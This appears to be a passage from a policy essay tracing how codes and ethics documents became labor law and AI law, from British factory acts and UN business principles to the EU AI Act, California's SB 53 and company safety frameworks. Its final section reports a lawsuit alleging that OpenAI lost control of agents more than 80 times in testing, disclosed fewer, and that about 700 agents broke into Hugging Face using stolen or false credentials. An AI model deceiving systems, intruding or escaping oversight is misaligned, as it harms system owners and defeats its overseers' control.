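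Seidman gives most weight to outside pressure. She found that no company showed interest in the code until there were protests in both countries, and that companies accepted stricter versions because activists kept rejecting the code and demanding withdrawal. Pressure also came through institutions, since a university or pension fund with many shares could get an answer from head office when an individual shareholder or shopper usually could not. She allows that public grades may have changed how some managers thought about their obligations, but concludes that codes are "only a feeble substitute" for national regulation and that a good code would strengthen local labor law.

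The two views are compatible, because one is about why companies signed and the other is about what happened to the text afterwards. Companies that signed to avoid a law helped create its wording. Their resistance probably affected its content too, since the act left out the penalties Sullivan wanted. It is less clear whether the code delayed the law. Five years passed between Sullivan's testimony and the act, and opponents cited the voluntary program throughout as an argument against legislation. But Congress might well have done nothing in 1981 even without the code.

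Critics also predicted that a compulsory code would drive American companies out of South Africa. Many did leave in 1986 and 1987, but the uprising, the failing economy and the act's other sanctions are more likely reasons than a rule with almost no penalty.

In 1979 the apartheid government let Black workers join registered unions, on the advice of the Wiehahn Commission, an official inquiry into labor law. Strikes and a shortage of skilled workers gave the government stronger reasons to act than Sullivan's code did, although *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* quotes reports from the time that credited the code with prompting the commission's work. The code's influence on the union reform is doubtful because the 1977 version did not mention unions. Sullivan added them in May 1979, the month the commission published its first findings.

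### The UN Guiding Principles in France and Germany

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a second test. They came from a UN expert, and companies do not sign them. John Ruggie, a political scientist, became the UN's special representative on the subject in 2005, after governments had abandoned an earlier UN code for multinationals. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed his 31 principles in June 2011. They state that governments must protect people from abuses by companies, that companies should respect human rights, and that victims need access to a remedy.

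The most influential part of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights is human rights due diligence. A company should look for harm that it or its suppliers cause, act on what it finds, track whether the action works and report on it publicly. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, made clear that they created no new obligations in international law, which helps explain why both governments and business groups accepted them.

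Some governments then used the Guiding Principles as a reason to oppose binding rules. In 2014 Ecuador and South Africa proposed negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. The United States and the EU countries on the UN Human Rights Council voted against the proposal, arguing that a treaty would distract from carrying out the principles. It passed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions, but the negotiations have still not produced a treaty.

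In France the principles became a starting point for legislation. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers sewing for Western brands. Auditors had recently inspected one of the building's factories under a voluntary industry code. French legislators, unions and campaign groups spent almost four years getting a law passed over the objections of the main employers' federations.

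France's duty of vigilance law of March 2017 covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm in its own operations and at its regular suppliers. Each company writes its own plan, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. But a court can order the company to improve the plan, and victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

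Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, or €30 million if the failure caused damage. France's Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect, because terms such as "human rights" and "fundamental freedoms" were too vague to support a punishment. The Guiding Principles had won wide agreement partly by being general, but the same generality made the fines unconstitutional.

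French workers have a larger role than South African workers had under Sullivan's code. A company must consult unions when it sets up its system for reporting problems, and unions can go to court. In December 2023, in a case brought by the union SUD PTT, a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to improve its plan. The union had raised the treatment of undocumented workers at subcontractors. This was the first ruling under the law on whether a plan was adequate, and an appeals court upheld it in June 2025.

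Germany came closest to directly testing whether companies would follow a code voluntarily. In 2016 the government asked companies to follow the Guiding Principles and set a target that at least half of those with more than 500 employees should have due diligence procedures by 2020. It said it would consider a law if they fell short. A government survey in 2020 found that only 13 to 17 percent met the standard. Employers disputed the survey's method, but it relied on companies' own answers, which usually overstate compliance.

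The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act followed in 2021. It applied to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany from January 2023, and to those with at least 1,000 from January 2024. A federal agency can fine the largest companies that violate it up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover and exclude them from public contracts for up to three years. Parliament did not create a new right for victims to claim damages, one of the employers' main fears.

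The German case supports the view that a code can prepare the way for law, but the German government, unlike Congress with Sullivan's code, had set a target and a deadline in advance and said what would happen if companies missed the target. That made it harder for employers to argue in 2020 that the voluntary approach needed more time.

### The EU directive before and after the cuts

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in June 2024, extended the approach to all member states and to large foreign companies selling in Europe, and added fines and a common rule on liability. Eight months later, before any company had to comply, the European Commission proposed to scale it back. In April 2025 the EU postponed the first deadlines by a year, and in February 2026 it adopted the final cuts.

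| | Directive of June 2024 | After the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million in turnover within the EU | Over €1.5 billion within the EU |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 to July 2029 | July 2029 |
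| Highest fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | No more than 3 percent |
| Victims' claims | A common EU rule on liability | Left to each country's law |
| Climate plan | Companies must adopt one and carry it out | No duty |

By estimates at the time, about 70 percent of the companies originally covered would no longer be covered. The new employee threshold is close to the one in France's 2017 law, the first national law of this kind, so the two laws have a similar scope. The EU law still requires the basic steps of due diligence, but in a weaker form.

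After Rana Plaza, the pressure on legislators came mostly from unions and campaigners. But by 2025 European governments were worried about slow growth and American tariffs, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for scrapping the directive. The United States and Qatar, which sell Europe natural gas, warned that the directive could endanger supplies. Seidman's point about outside pressure therefore seems to apply to statutes as well as codes, at least until companies have to comply with the statutes and people have begun to rely on them.

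The main employers' federations and ExxonMobil lobbied for the rules to be cut deeply or repealed. But several large companies that already had due diligence programs, including Unilever, Nestlé and Ferrero, asked the Commission in January 2025 not to reopen them. This is some evidence that voluntary practice can create business support for a law, though in this case the support was too weak to protect most of the law.

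Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to replace the national act with a law based on the directive. That September, the cabinet approved a bill to end the act's reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations. If Germany also adopts the EU's new threshold, following the Guiding Principles will become voluntary again for companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, which have had binding duties since 2023 or 2024.

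## Documents that failed and laws that went unenforced

Unlike the EU directive, Britain's first factory act took effect on schedule, in December 1802, and remained law. But hardly anyone enforced it for the next three decades.

### Percival's resolutions and the act of 1802

In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the county magistrates asked local doctors to investigate. Thomas Percival and his colleagues could not find out how it had started, but they thought crowding and overwork had made it worse. They asked for shorter days, especially for children under 14. Parishes placed orphans and pauper children with employers as apprentices, and magistrates had to approve these apprenticeships. The magistrates resolved to refuse approval to any mill that worked children at night or for more than ten hours a day. Hutchins and Harrison, in *A History of Factory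 Legislation*, considered this the earliest attempt by a public body to limit children's hours.

Percival went further in January 1796, in five resolutions he wrote for the Manchester Board of Health, which he and other doctors had recently formed. He wrote that the mills spread fever, weakened even workers who didn't catch it, wore children out with night work and long days, and kept them from schooling. He added that some mills already had good rules, which showed that reform was practical. If other methods failed, he wanted Parliament to pass "a general system of laws" for all such mills.

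Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and member of Parliament who had taken Percival's advice, introduced the bill in 1802. He later explained that his own factories were badly managed and that he had no time to fix them himself. The link between Percival's resolutions and the law is unusually well supported, because Peel read the resolutions to a parliamentary committee in 1816, in a passage reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, a German social history of England.

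Parliament's act was narrower than a general system. Its limit of 12 hours a day and its required lessons covered only apprentices. For other mill workers, it required whitewashed walls and more windows. One member proposed covering everyone, but opponents thought it absurd to extend a bill about educating apprentices to free workers. Steam power then let owners build in towns, where they could hire local children without taking apprentices, so the apprentice rules covered a shrinking share of the children in the mills.

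The *Factory Act 1802* relied on unpaid visitors for enforcement. Magistrates had to appoint two a year for each county or district, normally a magistrate and a clergyman with no interest in any mill. The visitors could enter mills and had to report on them, but they could decide how often to go. An owner who broke the rules faced a fine of £2 to £5, less than the £5 to £10 for obstructing a visitor.

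Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments declined and the visitors rarely reported. The act required owners to register their mills, but fewer and fewer did. Peel was one of the few who continued. Some visitors took the job seriously but were amateurs. One reported, apparently without measuring the room, that 16 apprentices slept in a space fit for eight. Hutchins and Harrison describe visits and reports under the act but no prosecutions, and they found that people in some districts did not know the act existed.

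Innes still thinks the act was important, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions. This seems right, but the act did little to help children working in mills in 1810.

### Oastler's campaign and the inspectors

The manufacturer Robert Owen drafted a stronger bill that included paid, qualified inspectors. Parliament removed the inspectors from the act it passed in 1819 and left enforcement to the magistrates. Two later acts barred mill owners and their close relatives from hearing cases, but also cut the time for making a complaint from three months to three weeks. An informer could claim half the fine, which was by then £10 to £20. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, and a worker who informed on his employer could not expect to find another job in the district. Many spinners also hired their own child assistants,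 so they had reason to keep quiet.

Richard Oastler, a Tory who had campaigned against slavery in the West Indies, learned about the Yorkshire mills from a manufacturer in September 1830. He began writing to newspapers about "Yorkshire slavery" and demanded a ten-hour day for everyone under 21. Workers' groups called Short Time Committees took up the demand. In April 1832 more than 12,000 people attended a meeting in York, many of whom had walked through the night in the rain. Michael Sadler, a member of Parliament, collected evidence for a ten-hour bill, and the government responded by appointing a commission. The campaigners boycotted the commission, but to general surprise it recommended a law.

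Oastler and his allies made it very hard for the government to do nothing. Poulett Thompson, a minister who helped carry the 1833 act, called it "an evil forced upon the Government." But the campaigners contributed much less to enforcing the act. Oastler had suggested flogging and the pillory for offenders, and his allies ridiculed the proposed inspectors as future tools of the mill owners.

The commission got the idea of inspectors mainly from manufacturers, many of whom wanted to hold their competitors to the hours they already kept themselves. Hutchins and Harrison partly credit Edwin Chadwick, a commissioner who believed in central administration. The campaigners had good reason to suspect the manufacturers' motives, but they were wrong to dismiss inspection, and by 1836 they were beginning to defend it.

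| | Act of 1802 | Act of 1833 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on hours | Apprentices in cotton and woolen mills: 12 hours a day | Most powered textile mills: 48 hours a week for children under 13, phased in by 1836; 69 hours a week for others under 18 |
| Minimum age | None | Nine, except in silk mills |
| Enforcers | Two unpaid visitors for each county or district | Four salaried inspectors for the whole United Kingdom |
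| Powers | Enter mills, report on them and require a doctor during an outbreak | Enter day or night, question people under oath, make binding rules and convict offenders |
| Fine for breaking the rules | £2 to £5 | £1 to £20, or less if the breach was not willful |
| Reports | To county magistrates | To a government minister, at least twice a year |

Parliament admitted in the *Factories Act 1833* that the provisions on visitors "were not duly carried into execution." The new inspectors were better equipped but far too few. There were 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament, so an inspector who saw a different mill every working day would have needed more than three years to visit his share. The government could appoint assistants, but the act barred them from the rooms where manufacturing took place. Leonard Horner, the longest-serving of the early inspectors, earned £1,000 a year and had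 to pay his own travel costs, according to Martin's *Leonard Horner*.

Many owners and workers evaded the law. In an 1836 report held by The National Archives, an inspector described boys who had worked from six on Friday morning until four on Saturday afternoon, stopping only for meals and an hour at midnight. Children needed a doctor's certificate of age, and a boy in Glasgow went from one doctor to the next collecting certificates to sell. One schoolmaster could not read the attendance voucher he had signed with a mark.

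In *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner told the home secretary in January 1839 that evasion was common. But a year later he told a parliamentary committee that about nine-tenths of mills probably obeyed the 12-hour limit for older children. He explained that competitors could see a mill's lights at night and complain, but could not see how long the younger children had been inside. The shorter limit for those children was therefore much harder to enforce.

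Historians disagree about how successful the prosecutions were. A. E. Peacock (1984) argued that the inspectors prosecuted successfully between 1833 and 1855, and *Success or failure?* (Bartrip, 1985) is a reply to him. Conviction counts are hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that owners obeyed or that no inspector came. Fines stayed small for decades. In the early 1860s a man in Burnley paid £3 for employing two young people without certificates, according to a list from The National Archives. By 1894 inspectors were bringing thousands of cases a year, and courts dismissed only 75 out of 3,220, according to Hansard.

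The inspectors' reports may have done as much good as their prosecutions. Some owners had been shuffling children's shifts and breaks so that nobody could tell how long each child had worked. Horner proposed counting every young person's day from when the first of them started work, and Parliament adopted this in 1844, along with the inspectors' advice on guarding machinery. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) also credits Horner and his colleagues with helping to establish that officials should serve the public, when many people still treated public office as a source of private income.

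### Two UN codes for multinational companies

Percival's proposal at least led to a statute, but governments never adopted the code of conduct for transnational corporations that the UN worked on from 1977 to 1992. Developing countries had wanted such a code since the early 1970s, when it emerged that ITT, an American company, had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. They wanted companies to obey local law, stay out of politics and disclose more about their finances.

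The United States, other Western governments and business groups would accept only a voluntary code. They also wanted it to protect companies, for example by guaranteeing compensation under international law when a government nationalized their property. Many Latin American governments insisted that national law should govern compensation. The Soviet bloc did not want the code to cover state-owned enterprises. The negotiators agreed on much of the text, but never on whether it would be binding. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, developing countries were competing for foreign investment and had less interest in fighting for the code. In 1992 the president of the General Assembly reported that agreement was not possible.

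Some of the content survived in voluntary texts. The OECD had issued its guidelines for multinationals in 1976, partly to get ahead of the UN, and the ILO adopted a declaration on the same subject a year later. People can now complain to a government office that a company has violated the OECD guidelines, but the office can't order the company to do anything.

Companies got much of what they had wanted from the code through binding treaties, while their own duties stayed voluntary. By the UN's count, the number of bilateral investment treaties rose from 385 at the end of 1989 to 1,857 ten years later, and many of them let a foreign company take a government to binding arbitration.

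The second attempt was the UN Norms on the human rights responsibilities of business, which a subcommission of 26 independent experts approved unanimously in August 2003. The Norms addressed duties directly to companies, including a duty to pay workers enough for them and their families to have an adequate standard of living. They also provided for UN monitoring and compensation for victims. As worded, this was one of the strictest living wage requirements that any international body has produced.

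But the experts had no power to impose the Norms. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers campaigned against them, arguing that human rights treaties bind states and that the text would shift governments' duties onto companies. Amnesty International and other human rights groups supported them. In April 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, said it had not requested the document, that the draft had "no legal standing" and that the subcommission should not monitor anyone under it.

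John Ruggie, whom the UN appointed the next year, rejected the Norms because he thought they exaggerated what international law already required of companies. He kept the idea that companies have responsibilities of their own, but put it in the softer Guiding Principles, which did not include the wage clause as a separate duty. The Norms may have helped Ruggie by making his proposal look moderate to business, though this is hard to test.

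### The American bishops' letter of 1986

In November 1986 the U.S. Catholic bishops approved *Economic Justice for All*, a pastoral letter on the American economy, by 225 votes to 9. They asked for full employment, a higher minimum wage, better welfare benefits and stronger legal protection for workers who wanted to form unions. Ryan had set out much the same goals in the Bishops' Program of 1919.

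The best-organized opponents of the bishops' letter were other Catholics. William Simon, a former Treasury secretary, chaired a commission of lay Catholics that published a defense of American capitalism in November 1984, just before the bishops released their first draft. The Reagan administration was trying to shrink many of the programs that the bishops wanted to expand. The bishops told readers that their policy proposals carried less moral authority than their principles, so a Catholic senator could praise the letter and still vote against all of its proposals.

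The letter lacked an effective intermediary. The bishops had lobbyists in Washington but no political party like Germany's Centre Party, and union membership had fallen to less than a fifth of American workers. Most Catholic voters had supported Reagan in 1984.

Some of what the bishops wanted did happen. They thought families below the poverty line should pay no income tax. A tax law that Reagan signed three weeks before their final vote largely achieved this. Their earlier drafts may have helped a little, but the law had broad support from both parties for other reasons. Congress raised the minimum wage from $3.35 to $4.25 in two steps by 1991, though after inflation the new rate was worth less than the old one had been in 1981. In 1996 Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, over the bishops' objections.

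City governments revived the living wage. In 1994 a coalition of Baltimore churches and a public employees' union won an ordinance that required city contractors to pay at least $6.10 an hour, and many other cities copied it. Church members had seen people with jobs lining up at their food pantries, and this probably influenced the campaign more than a letter from eight years earlier.

### Counting the forgotten documents

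Historians of labor law usually start with an important law and look for the texts behind it, or start with a text that people still celebrate. Both methods leave out most of the documents that led nowhere. Texts also become famous partly because they succeeded. If Parliament had ignored Percival, few people would have reprinted his resolutions. Institutions add to the problem by commemorating their own documents and claiming credit for the laws that followed.

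An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose churches, professions and international bodies published 200 documents on working conditions, and historians remember 20 of them.

| Invented example | Remembered | Forgotten | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents published | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Documents with some content in law within 30 years | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Apparent success rate | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |

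Someone who studied only the famous documents would conclude that most documents lead to law, when about one in ten does. Suppose that governments seriously enforced only 14 of those 21 laws, and that half of the 14 would have passed without the document. That leaves 7 successes out of 200 documents, or 3.5 percent. Percival's resolutions would count as a success in the table but fail the enforcement test, at least until 1833.

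Counting this way can also make the prospects look worse than they are. Many forgotten documents repeat the same few proposals, and a proposal can become law even if most of the documents containing it had no effect. The UN Norms count as a failure, but some of their content reached French law through the Guiding Principles. The success rate therefore depends partly on whether one counts documents or proposals.

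Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of moral documents on labor and traced what happened to each, so the share that became law is unknown. For comparison, only about 1 or 2 percent of the bills and resolutions introduced in recent US Congresses became law in their own right, although others passed as parts of larger bills. Those proposals already had a legislator behind them and a text ready to enact, and most moral documents have neither.

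ILO conventions offer a better comparison because they deal with labor. The organization has adopted more than 190 of them since 1919, and its 187 members have registered somewhat more than 8,000 ratifications. If every member had ratified every convention, there would be about 36,000, so the overall rate is a little under a quarter. That figure includes outdated conventions that governments no longer have any reason to ratify. Rates for individual conventions vary enormously:

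| Convention | Approximate ratifications | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Worst forms of child labor (1999) | 187 | 100% |
| Freedom of association (1948) | 158 | 84% |
| Machinery for setting minimum wages (1928) | 105 | 56% |
| Minimum wages that take account of families' needs (1970) | 54 | 29% |
| Eight-hour day in industry (1919) | 52 | 28% |
| Rights of people working at home (1996) | 13 | 7% |

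Governments have been much more willing to ban the worst child labor than to make commitments on wages and hours. More of them accepted a duty to have a procedure for setting minimum wages than a duty to consider a family's needs when setting them.

Encyclicals and company codes will probably do worse than these conventions, which governments, employers and unions negotiate specifically for ratification. But ratification is an imperfect measure of what happens to workers. The United States has ratified none of the three conventions on wages and hours in the table, yet it has had a federal minimum wage and overtime law since 1938. A country can also ratify a convention and then send out too few inspectors to enforce it, just as Britain sent out too few to enforce its factory acts.

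## AI principles that have entered law

Almost all the AI ethics documents that researchers had reviewed by 2022 were recommendations without legal force. They were even less binding than ILO conventions, which at least bind the governments that ratify them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) reports that governments and companies together produced 48 percent of the documents, in roughly equal shares. Transparency, safety and fairness were the most common principles, while labor rights got little attention.

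Corrêa and colleagues doubted that the documents had changed how anyone built software. They cited interviews with developers at three Finnish health startups. The interviewers had expected people in the health field to take ethics more seriously. The developers agreed that transparency was a goal but did not formally pursue it. When asked about responsibility, one said theirs was "to keep the project on schedule."

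Since then, legislators in the EU, California and New York have enacted parts of these documents, in places almost word for word. But the text they copied most closely was a definition, and the American statutes omit the companies' most demanding promise, to stop if a model was too dangerous.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

OECD member governments adopted AI principles in May 2019, covering human rights, transparency, security and accountability. Legislators borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system more directly than any of the principles. The definition determines which products a law covers, so a narrow one can exempt a whole industry.

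| Text | What an AI system is | Its objectives | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | A "machine-based system" | "Human-defined" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Software made with listed techniques | "Human-defined" | Generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | A "machine-based system" | "Explicit or implicit" | Generates predictions, recommendations or decisions |
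| OECD, revised November 2023 | A "machine-based system" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Infers" from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A "machine-based system" | "Explicit or implicit" | The same as the OECD's revised text |

The Act's preamble says that the definition should match the work of international organizations, so the OECD's influence is much better documented than Leo's influence on Higgins. But influence ran both ways. The phrase "explicit or implicit" objectives was in the Parliament's position five months before the OECD adopted it. Most EU governments also belong to the OECD, so to some extent the same governments were writing the definition in both places.

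California's SB 53 also describes AI as inferring from its input how to generate outputs. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, consider the OECD's definition useful because it covers systems that only advise people. Someone who can't match a system's reasoning may do what it recommends.

The definition has applied in the EU since February 2, 2025. It carries no penalty of its own. Regulators, and ultimately the courts, decide whether a disputed product falls under it.

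### Seven requirements and the rules for high-risk AI

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its use, for example in credit, education, policing or employment. Providers of chatbots and some other systems must disclose that the systems are AI. The Act sets no specific duties for most remaining systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

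Most of the high-risk duties come from an earlier ethics document. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups, and in April 2019 they published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Two years later, the Commission wrote in its explanation of the proposed Act that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from those guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had tried out. Few pieces of evidence in the history of labor law are as direct as this statement, but Peel's testimony about Percival is one of them.

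| Experts' requirement, 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management throughout the system's life, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training data; older EU law covers most privacy questions |
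| Transparency | Automatic logs, technical documentation and instructions for the organization using the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data; consulting affected people stays voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty; the Act encourages voluntary codes |
| Accountability | A conformity check before sale, and fines; no new right to damages |

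The requirements that engineers could turn into a procedure became legal duties, while well-being, the broadest of the seven requirements, stayed voluntary. The experts also wanted people to have redress when AI harmed them, and the Commission proposed a separate directive on damages in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. The guidelines would have told the developer to avoid unfair bias. Under the Act, the developer must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, tell the bank how accurate it is and make sure a loan officer can overrule a score. National authorities can fine a developer that doesn't do this up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

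None of these duties applies yet. The rules for listed uses such as credit start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

One reason for the wait is that the Act relies largely on technical standards to define words like "appropriate," and those standards are unfinished. A company that follows an official EU standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

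Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) object to leaving so much to such bodies. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write the details, but the details often involve moral choices, such as how much unfairness to accept in return for efficiency. They call the result a "democratic deficit." They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, whose services companies would have to buy. Anthropic would presumably be one of those companies, but the objection holds regardless of who makes it. The Act's headings come from the experts' guidelines, but a committee of engineers may end up deciding what fairness means in practice.

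### From company frameworks to statutes

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to publish a safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. These frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

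The EU used this approach to fill in the details of a general duty. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU code of practice of July 2025 explains how to meet these requirements. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework and decide in advance which risks are acceptable. They also agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, which is the closest the Seoul promise to stop has come to becoming law.

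Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. The Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply, but the European Parliament's research service points out that only official standards bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission has not yet requested any such standards for these models.

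In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year's bill, SB 53, was less strict and relied on frameworks that the companies were already writing. In its findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily but that reporting across the industry was inconsistent.

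California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law lost safety and liability provisions and that industry lobbying weakened it.

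New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

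| Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Highest penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risk, check data, keep records and allow human oversight | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No: December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risk and report incidents | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
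| EU code of practice | Write and follow a framework; proceed only if risks are acceptable | The AI Office, through the Act | None of its own | Yes, for signatories |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No: January 1, 2027 |

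### How a law can enforce a text the company wrote

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company sets its risk thresholds, secures its models and handles the risks of using them internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to outside testing of any model that scores above 50 percent on a hacking test. If it releases a model that scores 60 percent and skips the outside testing, it breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the developer first raised the threshold to 70 percent, the release would be lawful, and the developer would have 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

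Of the three measures of hardness, SB 53 rates high on obligation but lets the regulated company decide how precise its framework is. Delegation is moderate because a prosecutor and a court can enforce the framework but cannot order a stricter one under SB 53. French judges have that power under the duty of vigilance law.

There are good arguments for this design. Developers know more than legislators about their own models, and they can update a framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A framework may also contain promises that no legislature would have passed. But once breaking a promise can cost a developer money, a careful lawyer will advise making fewer or vaguer promises.

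A dispute over vague wording arose within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording on this had been ambiguous. It is hard to say who was right, and that is a problem because OpenAI benefits from the ambiguity and can also rewrite the framework.

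### Delays, cuts and a withdrawn promise

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concluded that the EU had only gained time. She seems to be right that the substance mostly survived. The seven requirements fared much better than the sustainability directive, which lost most of the companies it was meant to cover. The amending law also added prohibitions, including one on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. These took effect on December 2, 2026.

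Colorado cut more from its 2024 AI act, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that drops this general duty of care and starts in January 2027. The new act still requires that people receive notice when AI plays a large part in certain important decisions about them, and it lets them ask for a human to review a bad outcome.

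The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of these laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and no federal action has so far displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

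In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its framework. It had previously committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In the new version, it dropped this commitment, promised regular reports on risk, and separately listed the precautions it thought the whole industry should take. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would go ahead.

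This argument has some force. Some mill owners wanted a factory law because they too feared less careful competitors. But the earlier promise was valuable because it did not depend on competitors. SB 53 could not prevent the change, since it only requires the company to publish and explain the change. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, still requires the company to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, although the company sets the criteria and makes the first judgment itself.

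### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Safety frameworks exist to prevent this kind of event, but the suit relies mainly on laws other than SB 53.

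The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two much older sources of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the civil code lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is a harm to rights that a community shares. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint, divides the claims as follows:

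- OpenAI acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match.
- It deceived the public about how safe its models and tests were, and its agents deceived other companies' systems with stolen or false credentials.
- It created a public nuisance by breaking into other people's systems and by endangering anyone with a device connected to the internet.

OpenAI's own commitments matter mainly to the second claim. The complaint alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies." It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

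In effect, the state is using OpenAI's promises as evidence that it misled people, rather than enforcing the promises themselves. If OpenAI had never mentioned monitoring, it would have had no duty to monitor under this claim, although the unfairness and nuisance claims could still apply.

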